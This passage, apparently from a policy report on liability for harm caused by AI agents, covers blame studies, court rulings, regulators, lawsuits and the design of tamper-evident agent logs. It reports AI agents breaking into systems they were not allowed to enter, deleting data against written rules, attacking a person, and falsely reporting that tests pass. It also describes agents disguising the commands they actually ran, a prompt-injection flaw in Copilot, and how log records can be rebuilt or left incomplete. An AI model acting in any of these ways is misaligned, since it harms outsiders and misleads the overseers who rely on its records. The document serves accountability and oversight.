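The experiments so far are about who gets the blame after harm. Köbis and colleagues studied an earlier decision, whether to have a machine do something dishonest. In their 2025 experiments, people were more willing to get dishonest results through a machine when they could give it a general goal or train it on examples, according to *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper. Machines also followed fully unethical instructions more readily than human delegates did, and safeguards only partly prevented this.

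Suppose a landlord wants an agent to let a flat for more than it is worth. The landlord could tell the agent to invent rival applicants, which is plainly dishonest, or could just tell it to "get the highest rent you can". If the agent invents applicants after the vaguer instruction, the landlord can truthfully say that nobody told it to. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people would blame the landlord less for the vague instruction than for the explicit one. If so, a person who wants a dishonest result has a reason to be vague, and may be counting on the excuse that "the agent decided".

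This connection is an inference, since participants in Carro and Lagnado's studies had no reason to think the user secretly hoped for hacking. People would presumably judge the user more harshly if they knew of such a hope. An investigator who finds a vague instruction should therefore also look for signs of what the operator wanted, such as whether the operator saw earlier dishonest results and left the instruction unchanged.

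*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* proposes that a highly personalised agent, trained on years of someone's decisions, might feel like an extension of that person, who would then not notice when its actions became harmful. An operator in this position could watch it happen and still honestly say "I did not realise". By contrast, earlier research mostly attributes misconduct through delegation to people feeling distant from what their delegate does. The paper offers its explanation as a theory for others to test and reports no experiment.

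### How the experiments compare

The experiments agree most on the importance of choice. Participants blamed a human less for a crime that an AI system had chosen, and drone supervisors felt less responsible when they had only one option. These reactions roughly fit the view that people are responsible for what they knew about and could have prevented.

The results also suggest that how much people blame a user depends on who else they could blame. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI system, some jurors increased the user's share of the blame. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer, or divided the AI system in two, the user's ratings fell. Jurors' shares had to add up to 100%, so removing one party meant that another's share had to rise, but Carro and Lagnado's participants had no such constraint. Readers may therefore blame the user more when a news story names only the user and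 the agent than when it also describes the developer.

Studies appear to conflict on how readily people blame an AI system. Almost two-thirds of the mock jurors gave it no fault, yet Carro and Lagnado found an average blame rating of 74 when it had chosen the crime. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The jurors had just learned a legal test and had to divide a fixed total, while the other participants scored each party separately. The crime was also deliberate, whereas the jurors judged accidents. Earlier research on cars is mixed too. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed automated drivers less than human ones when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

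The findings about companies are harder to reconcile. Some jurors moved blame away from the company, while Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the developer severely. One likely reason is that participants knew the developer in their story had either ignored a dangerous test result or failed to run the test. People may blame a company readily when they know of a specific decision it got wrong. That would give companies a reason to leave such decisions out of their first account, as OpenAI did with the warnings its staff had received before the attack on Hugging Face.

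None of these experiments tested a real operator's statement. The researchers described what had happened, and participants could take the description as true. After an actual incident, people often hear first from someone with a reason to slant the account, and they may discount it for that reason or accept it because they have no other. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group Amazon's "user error, not AI error" explanation and another a neutral summary of the Kiro outage, then telling both about the missing second approval and seeing whether their judgments converged. The delay before telling them would matter, because OpenAI's readers had five weeks to settle on an opinion before the company disclosed the earlier warnings.

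## Whether courts and regulators accept these accounts

A court has to decide whether an operator's account changes who pays for the harm. That usually depends on whether the defendant caused the harm by breaking a legal duty.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. It told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could book a flight and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay.

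Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result. This test does not require a human to have chosen the chatbot's words. The tribunal found that Moffatt met it. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, adds that the tribunal considered his reliance reasonable and accepted that he would not have flown last-minute at full fare.

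Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In the passage that *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024) discusses, the tribunal read this argument as "in effect" calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and noted that the airline had not explained its position. News reports often present that description as the airline's own. The argument as recorded was also much broader than a claim about AI, since it would have excused the airline when a human clerk misquoted a fare.

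The tribunal called the submission "remarkable" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything there.

The ruling is a limited guide to cases about agents. It does not bind other courts, and the airline barely made its case. Lenczner Slaght (2024), another law firm, points out that an employee represented Air Canada and that apparently nobody gave evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot. The tribunal therefore never considered whether a supplier was at fault. Blaming a supplier would probably have failed against Moffatt, who had dealt only with the airline, but it might have helped the airline recover its money from the supplier. Hugging Face would also need a different legal claim, because Moffatt was a customer who relied on the chatbot's statement, while Hugging Face had not relied on anything OpenAI's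 agents wrote.

### What California's AB 316 bars and what it allows

California's Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm "may not assert" as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

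The section still allows defendants any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". They may also present evidence that other people or organisations were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The legislature clarified these exceptions in amendments of 2 September 2025, according to its analysis of the bill (California Legislature, 2025).

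AB 316 does not make anyone liable who wasn't already. The same analysis cites California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and a plaintiff who relies on that rule still has to show carelessness. The table shows how the section applies to operators' arguments.

| What the operator argues | Effect of section 1714.46 | What the court would still have to decide |
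|---|---|---|
| "The agent did it by itself, so I am not liable" | Bars the argument | Nothing further on this point |
| "Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm" | Allows it | Whether a careful operator with the same set-up would have expected it |
| "Nothing I did caused the harm" | Allows it | Whether the harm would have happened anyway |
| "The developer, a supplier or the user was at fault" | Allows it | How much each of them contributed |
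| "I told it not to" | Does not mention it | Whether an instruction alone was a reasonable precaution |
| "What it produced was correct" | Does not mention it | Whether correctness matters to the claim: truth usually defeats a defamation claim, but good code does not authorise a break-in |

The first two arguments can rest on the same facts. A lawyer for MJ Rathbun's operator could not tell a California jury that the agent chose to attack Scott Shambaugh and that the operator was therefore not liable, but could say that no agent was known to have done such a thing before and that a careful person would not have expected it. The jury would hear about the agent's independence either way, but the second argument is still an improvement because it focuses the jury on what the operator should have known.

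AB 316's exception for other parties' fault covers only people and organisations, so a defendant should not be able to assign a share of the blame to the agent. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors got a similar instruction, and some of them then moved the agent's share to the victim or the user, which AB 316 does not prevent.

### Ferguson's hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he took a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and rejected the idea that agents break loose or have desires. He said that in "a lot of these circumstances" companies had announced that agents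 escaped their control, but the audit trails showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

Ferguson made a factual claim about what the records contain and a moral claim about who should answer for the harm. The factual claim fits some cases. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company, and it attacked a real one with the same name, so someone had at least ordered an attack.

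Ferguson's claim does not fit the attack on Hugging Face well. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, which many of them recognised as off limits. At PocketOS, nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, and it broke written rules. Brinsa agrees that this case complicates the claim. Ferguson did say "a lot" and not "all", but the exceptions include the most serious incident of the year.

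Ferguson could have accepted that agents sometimes act against instructions and still held their operators responsible. If a delivery driver takes a short cut that his employer has forbidden and hits a cyclist, the employer is generally liable, even though the driver chose to disobey. Denying that agents act against instructions can also hinder investigations, because an investigator who expects every audit trail to end in an order may stop looking once they find one and never learn why the agent went beyond it.

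The hammer comparison also leaves open whether the maker or the user should be held liable. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The agency set aside the resulting order in December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the FTC faulted the original complaint for not alleging that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its users would break the law. By this reasoning, Jer Crane's company was the user in the PocketOS incident, and Cursor and Anthropic were only the makers. OpenAI is both maker and user when it tests its own agents, so the distinction doesn't help it.

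Makers face more legal risk if they exaggerate. Brinsa notes that, in the same dissent, Ferguson backed a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. A company that advertised guardrails that did not work might be in a position more like DoNotPay's than Rytr's.

### The FTC inquiry

A speech by an FTC chairman is not legally binding. To win a case, the agency would have to prove an unfair or deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that Ferguson himself argued in his Rytr dissent that unfairness requires a substantial injury that people could not avoid. Ferguson also said in Austin that it was too early for new laws. President Trump takes a similar position, calling fears about AI a hoax but saying that the government can use existing laws against AI companies for harm they cause.

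Five days after the speech, the FTC confirmed that it was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before the attack on Hugging Face, and *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) cites a New York Post report that it had been under way for months. An official told Reuters that the attack had made the matter more urgent.

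The FTC planned to formally demand information and compel testimony from executives, including METR's, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). This power matters more than the speech because METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it, and the public had access to even less. The FTC could use it to check Ferguson's claim about audit trails, including in the cases where the claim seems to be wrong. Including METR might give the FTC evidence that doesn't come from the companies, but it could also make outside evaluators warier of taking on such investigations.

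### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that harms or endangers the community. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

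Bonta rejects the explanation that "the agent decided" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment without proper oversight. If he is right, it makes no difference that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests and broke its own internal policies.

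OpenAI's own documents support much of this, because they describe warnings from late May onwards. The allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly" may be harder to prove. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of trouble, but only ignoring them implies that it understood them. OpenAI partly answers the charge of ignoring signs by saying that its leaders did not grasp the significance of the July outage, but in doing so it all but concedes that it missed them.

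Bonta and OpenAI also appear to disagree about how the company discovered the incident. In its July post, OpenAI credited its own security team. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Dated alerts and messages should show which account is right.

Some allegations were new. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. How serious this is depends on what counts as losing control, since the total could include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a hospital's records. He also accuses the company of stonewalling. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few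 dozen redacted messages. If so, OpenAI told an investigator with legal powers little more than it had already told the public.

OpenAI first responded to the suit in an email to the Associated Press. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. He said the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

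OpenAI's complaint about being singled out may be fair, given Anthropic's similar incidents, but it is a risky argument here because if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI had good reason to expect it. The later safeguards are relevant to whether a judge needs to order more, but they don't show that the earlier ones were adequate.

Four advocacy groups made the point about foresight against five companies in the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and others against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleges that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions". Much of its evidence is the companies' own public warnings. Unlike Bonta, these plaintiffs readily describe agents as acting without human control.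 They treat this as part of the wrong, because a company that cannot control a machine has a reason not to run it. An operator who says it could not control its agent should therefore expect plaintiffs to use that statement against it.

Both complaints contain allegations and not findings, and the companies have had little time to answer them in court.

### Hacking laws and intent

Operators are most likely to succeed in disowning an agent's act when the law requires intent. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm thought civil and criminal hacking laws were poorly suited to dealing with what agents do, though he did not regard agents as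 independent of their creators.

OpenAI's staff intended their agents to break into test servers, but nothing public suggests that anyone intended them to break into Hugging Face. The agents may have known they shouldn't, but a prosecutor can't charge an agent, because it is not a legal person. The law may therefore find the intent only in something that can't be charged. "The agent decided" is a stronger argument here than in an ordinary negligence case, because the operator is denying intent, an element of the offence that the prosecutor has to prove. AB 316 wouldn't help the prosecutor, because it concerns civil claims for harm and doesn't change what a federal crime requires.

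Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) likewise observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. In August, Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) stated that nobody could yet say who was liable. Two months later, Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) still found no clear answer in existing law.

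Requiring intent makes sense for people, because without it an employee who followed a bad link into the wrong database could be a criminal. With agents, the requirement gives operators one more reason to keep their instructions vague, since a vague instruction carries less risk of prosecution than an order to break in. Congress could reduce this incentive by extending the law to operators who knowingly disregard a serious risk that their agent will break in. That would cover a company that left agents running after it learned they were attacking outsiders, but probably not a hobbyist whose agent did so once without warning.

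Civil suits may test the existing law first. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". A ruling on whether an agent's access counts as its operator's would be useful to everyone who runs agents. Liu also reports that Ohm thought existing laws might offer some ways to hold companies liable, so the intent problem limits hacking law more than it limits the law in general.

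### Dividing fault among several companies

An operator that loses the argument about autonomy can still pay less by showing that others were at fault. It can then raise "user error" again, this time as a formal legal argument. Brinsa gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to help with a customer's complaint and wants only a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the company that built the application has set it to send without confirmation. The agent emails out private information. Each party can truthfully point to something another party did.

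Courts divide fault in ordinary accidents too, often with good reason. If PocketOS's customers sued over their lost bookings, it would be unfair to stop the company from showing that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. But someone harmed by an agent may not know which companies were involved, let alone which one chose the setting that contributed to the harm, and those companies hold the records. A defendant with good records can shift blame to one with poor records, even if the second was no more careless. An anonymous operator can avoid the dispute over fault entirely, because someone in Shambaugh's position may not know whom to sue.

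### Strict liability for operators

Under strict liability, an operator would have to pay for harm its agent caused even if it had taken reasonable care. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, expressed a broad version of the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned a bill to make technology firms liable for their agents' attacks, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Florida has already included a strict liability claim in a suit against OpenAI, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, though that case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users.

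The main advantage of strict liability is that most of the operator's excuses would stop mattering. A victim would have to prove that the agent caused the harm, but not what the operator ordered, read or foresaw, which is evidence the operator controls. An operator would therefore gain much less by deleting a virtual machine, as Rathbun's operator did. The rule would also put the cost on the party that benefits from the agent and decides what it can access. A company that takes every reasonable precaution can run a thousand risky agents under a negligence rule and leave victims to bear the remaining losses. It would have to consider whether it needs that many agents if strict liability made it pay for those losses.

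One serious objection to strict liability is that "operator" could come to mean whoever started the agent. A freelancer whose agent went wrong because of a hidden fault in the harness would then owe the full amount, and the law would have created a moral crumple zone of its own. Many individuals could not pay, so victims would gain little. Another serious objection is that strict liability could discourage companies from looking for harm. A company that had to pay for every intrusion it found might search its records less thoroughly than Anthropic did. Negligence law creates some of the same temptation, but a company confident that it had been careful would have less to fear.

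Strict liability could also deter useful work, which was Ferguson's worry about penalising the makers of general-purpose tools. How much it would deter depends partly on insurance. An insurer can estimate the loss from a deleted database and charge for it. But liability of any kind may be little use in a catastrophe. The advocacy groups' complaint cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover one. No company can pay for harm on that scale, so other rules would be needed to prevent it.

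The case for strict liability seems strongest when a company runs agents with broad access and they harm an outsider who never agreed to the risk. The company could pay the victim first and then recover a share from any supplier whose fault contributed. The businesses that have the records would then settle the question of fault among themselves. The case is much weaker for an employee or hobbyist using a product as its maker advised. Lawmakers could also reduce penalties, though not compensation, for companies that find and report an intrusion themselves. The employer in the delivery driver example is already subject to a rule much like strict liability, and still has good reason to find out why the driver took the short cut.

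## What an agent log must record, and who should write it

Finding out why an agent did something, or checking its operator's account of it, requires records made at the time. Even if MJ Rathbun's operator had kept the agent's machine, Scott Shambaugh would have had to trust that the operator had not altered its logs. A useful log therefore needs both the right contents and a writer the other side has some reason to believe.

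### From activity logs to whole trajectories

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on the subject, proposed agent identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs to help governments and the public learn who uses agents and for what. It defined an activity log as a record of certain inputs and outputs. Summaries might be enough for a low-risk agent, while a regulator might ask for every action of an agent in a high-risk setting. Logs may have to be kept after an agent stops running, because harm can surface long afterwards. The paper presents these measures as options and doesn't call for anyone to impose them yet.

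In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) base their list of what to log on the causes an investigator would want to test. They ask companies to keep the developer's and user's prompts, any outside text the model received, the model's written reasoning and actions, and separate logs for each part of the harness. For each tool, companies should also record how the agent got access to it and the tool's state before and after use.

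EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. The public advisories explain what could happen, but not whether the model mistook the commands hidden in the email for the user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft would need different fixes for those two failures.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 23 experts on how to report attacks on agents. It argues that a report should describe the agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls and memory use that led to the harm. It adds memory reads and writes to the earlier list, because an attacker can plant text in an agent's memory long before the text has any effect. It also adds the chain of delegation back to whoever started the task.

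Their most useful addition may be separating what an agent could do by design from what it did. Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, for instance, describes only the design.

The proposals disagree about whether to log the model's written reasoning. Ezell et al. and Pustozerova et al. want companies to keep it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out of their logging system because it varies between models, it raises privacy problems, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. These are good reasons not to require every operator to log the reasoning, but an operator who already has it should keep it. METR relied on such text to work out what OpenAI's agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

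### The fields of a useful log

The table combines these proposals with gaps that public incidents have exposed.

| What to record | Detail needed | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and persona file | Full text of every version, with the time and author of each change | Who added "Don't stand down" to MJ Rathbun's persona file? |
| Messages | Full text, sender and time | Did Rathbun's operator order or approve the attack? |
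| Tool calls | Tool and version, exact arguments, result | Did an agent that reported "All tests pass" run any tests? |
| Permissions | Credential used, what it allows, who granted it and when | Who set up the role that let Kiro delete the environment? |
| Approvals | The prompt shown, the exact action, who answered and when | Did Kiro ask anyone first? |
| Stop commands | Times when the user sent it, the harness received it and the agent stopped | Did Summer Yue's orders wait in a queue? |
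| Memory changes | Text before and after, and where the new text came from | Had Yue's agent saved her order to wait before it began deleting? |
| Compaction events | Time, text removed and the summary that replaced it | Did the summary include her order? |

The field tables in the 2025 and 2026 papers have no separate entry for compaction or for the receipt of a stop command. A full copy of the model's input at every step would capture much of this information, but an investigator would have to compare very long texts to find where one sentence disappeared. A short entry for each compaction would save that work.

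Exact arguments matter because "the agent requested a deletion" could mean deleting a test copy or a company's live database. They also matter for approvals, since someone who approved one deletion has not approved the next.

A log should record whose authority the agent was using as well as the login name. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the person who asked for a task, the agent that chose the action and the software that holds the credentials may all be separate. Pustozerova and colleagues also list authentication tokens among the things to document. The log should identify the token without containing a working copy, or anyone who can read the log can use it, just as the PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task.

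An entry for an invented deletion might look like this:

```
entry             1042
time              2026-11-03T14:07:31Z
phase             before the action
agent             booking-helper 2.3
instructions      version 7
persona file      version 14
requested by      user: front-desk (entry 1038)
tool              delete_volume 1.8
arguments         volume: vol-118, environment: production
credential        token-07, scope: all resources, granted by: it-admin
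approval          none requested
last compaction   entry 987
written by        gateway-2
previous hash     7be1...c4
```

An investigator could use entry 1038 and the two stored files to see what the front desk asked for, whether the instructions allowed a deletion, and that nobody approved it. A second entry would record the result.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft logging format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It requires one log entry before and one after any action by which a high-risk system changes something outside itself. The first entry is needed because someone who writes the log only afterwards can record a check that never took place. But the writer could also misstate when the first entry was made, so settling a dispute about timing requires a clock that the writer does not control.

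### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Anyone with access to an ordinary log file can edit it without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes most edits visible. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length, so that even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. Each entry's hash covers that entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an entry changes its hash and every later one.

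In a toy version, H is the remainder after dividing by 97, and each entry is a two-digit number. An agent reads 40 emails, deletes 25 and sends 3, and the chain starts from 00. Joining 00 and 40 gives 0040, with remainder 40. Joining 40 and 25 gives 4025, with remainder 48. Joining 48 and 03 gives 4803, with remainder 50. Later, somebody changes the number of deleted emails in the log from 25 to 05.

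| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the edit | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails read | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Emails deleted | 25 | 48 | 05 | 28 |
| Emails sent | 03 | 50 | 03 | 87 |

A checker who recalculates the second hash gets 28, but the log still has 48. If the editor replaces the 48 with 28, the third hash doesn't match instead, because 2803 leaves a remainder of 87 and the log has 50.

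The toy function has only 97 possible codes, so different entries will sometimes share one. Sharif's format uses SHA-256, which produces 64-character codes and makes it impractical to find a second text with the same code. The method is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recorder for agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

### What a valid chain can leave out

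An editor who controls the whole log can also replace the 50 with 87. The chain is then valid and shows five deleted emails. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges that anyone who administers both its log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

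A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent had deleted another 30 emails without logging it, all three hashes would be the same. If the harness had wrongly written 05 at the time, the chain would have protected that false entry from later changes just as it protects a true one. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, warns that a compromised system could suppress a real message and preserve a harmless substitute.

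Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries in a log, and completeness means that every event has an entry. Hash chains and signatures help only with integrity. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment from the preprint *Hearsay*, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small, but the hash chain's result was expected because a chain can only detect changes to entries already recorded. An operator therefore can't prove that its agent did nothing else just by showing that the log is tamper-evident.

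Log entries can also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured a log that silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. An investigator who finds a gap should rule out this kind of fault before suspecting a cover-up. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this fault by passing all entries through a single writer.

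### Checkpoints outside the operator's control

An operator can guard against the suspicion that it rebuilt the chain by regularly giving the latest hash to someone else. Suppose that on the evening of the deletion it sends a customer the latest hash, 50, and the number of entries, three. If the log later ends in 87, or has only two entries, the customer will know that somebody changed it. The customer learns nothing about the emails from these two numbers. A checkpoint like this proves that the entries existed by that evening, but not that they were true.

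Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that does this automatically. It groups entries into batches, combines each batch's hashes into one code and publishes that code on a public blockchain. They tested it on a log of 10,000 synthetic events by editing, deleting or reordering entries at ten positions. They also created alternative histories that start the same as the real log and then diverge, much as a rebuilt chain would.

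| Protection | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Alternative histories detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain and batches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain, batches and outside checkpoints | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because each entry stores only the hash of the one before it. The results for alternative histories matter most in a dispute with an operator, because an operator can rewrite its log and recalculate the chain and batches to match, and only the outside checkpoints detected this. All these scores match what the design predicts, so they show that the software works, but not how often it would catch a real operator altering its log.

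The overhead was low. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and the entry grew from 272 bytes to 512. For 100,000 events with a checkpoint every 100, the projected cost was $2.30 on a cheaper network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain, but $6,885 on Ethereum itself. An agent that acts once a second would then have at most 100 seconds of entries without a checkpoint. Cutting this to ten seconds raised the projected cost on the cheaper network to $22.95, which a company that can pay to run agents can afford.

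Structured fields also made the log easier to search. A keyword search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. The researchers had planted the failures and chosen the questions, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

Many operators don't need a blockchain, because two companies with a contract can agree on an auditor or a time-stamping service. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be cheaper and simpler. They recommend a public chain for parties who never agreed on anyone to trust, such as Shambaugh and the operator of MJ Rathbun. But the operator would have had to start publishing checkpoints before the attack, and an anonymous hobbyist has little reason to do that.

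Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that they do not aim for completeness, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. Such an action can be discovered only if someone else noticed it.

### Who should write and hold the log

An agent should not be the only author of its own log. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents could make a transcript show one command while another ran. Sharif's format allows agents with little or no verified identity to record themselves, but they should declare that they did. For all other agents, Sharif recommends a separate recorder such as a gateway, a program that every request has to pass through.

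According to the draft, a separate recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This is true of a gateway only if its owner has no such incentive either. A gateway run by the operator protects the log from the agent but not from the operator, whose account is usually the one people want to check. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another IETF draft, has the same limitation. The platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge them, but a dishonest platform could.

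A model provider is often better placed than its customer to write the log. It receives the model's whole input, so its records could show whether Yue's instruction was still in the context when her agent began deleting, or whether Rathbun's operator had typed an order to attack. The provider also has less reason than its customer to hide the customer's mistakes, though it may want to hide mistakes made by its own model.

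However, the provider may not have kept any records. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Rathbun's operator divided the agent's work among several providers, so none had the full record. When OpenAI tests its own agents, it is both provider and operator, so its logs are not an independent record.

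The service that an agent acts on can record the effects. GitHub could record when Rathbun's account posted a comment, and Railway could record which token was used for the deletion at PocketOS. Chan and colleagues note that such companies have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse. A service's logs usually don't show why an agent acted, and if a person and an agent share a login, they may not show which of them acted. The service can also be a party to the dispute, as Railway was. But an operator and a service that blame each other are unlikely to falsify their logs in the same way.

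Zhao therefore recommends that each deployment name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two logs. The comparison should run in both directions. If a mail server sent an email that is missing from the agent's log, the log is incomplete or someone else used the account. If the log contains an entry for an email that the server never sent, the action failed or the entry is false. Both logs need a shared identifier for each action, or nobody can reliably match their entries. Another draft on the IETF's site proposes an architecture in which separate systems pass such context along and each generates its own records.

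For a company, the second writer might be a mail server or a login system run by another department, with checkpoints held outside the company. A hobbyist has no other department, so the only realistic second writers are the provider and the services the agent uses. This is a good reason for them to keep agents' records for longer than 30 days after someone reports harm.

### Protecting the people in the log

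A log complete enough to settle a dispute will contain other people's private information. A full record of Yue's agent would include messages from everyone who had written to her. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about the agents becomes information about their users, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. They suggest collecting more information only where the risk is higher, and giving each investigator only the access they need.

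Sharif's format keeps raw inputs and outputs out of the audit log. An entry contains only a hash of the tool's arguments, and an operator who wants the originals has to store them elsewhere. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that nobody changed the original, but the hash proves very little if the original is gone. If MJ Rathbun's operator had used this format and then deleted the machine, the surviving hashes would have been almost useless.

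Hashing would not have fully protected the operator's privacy either. A person can guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match, although the draft states that nobody can recover content from its hash. An investigator could test "you respond, dont ask me" this way, and a snoop could test an email address.

Encryption is a better compromise. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, every event has its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read only three events out of a thousand. The auditor, not the operator, should choose which three, and can do so because the time and tool name of each event stay readable. This protection is weaker if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a batch, which unlocks every event in it.

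European data protection law can also require a company to erase personal data, which would normally break a hash chain. Sharif's format replaces the erased entry with a "tombstone" that records when and why the operator deleted the content. The tombstone also keeps the original hash, so that a checker can accept the break. An operator could abuse this to remove an embarrassing entry, so if a tombstone dates from just after an incident, the investigator should ask to see the erasure request.

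### What the EU requires, and the NIST and IETF drafts

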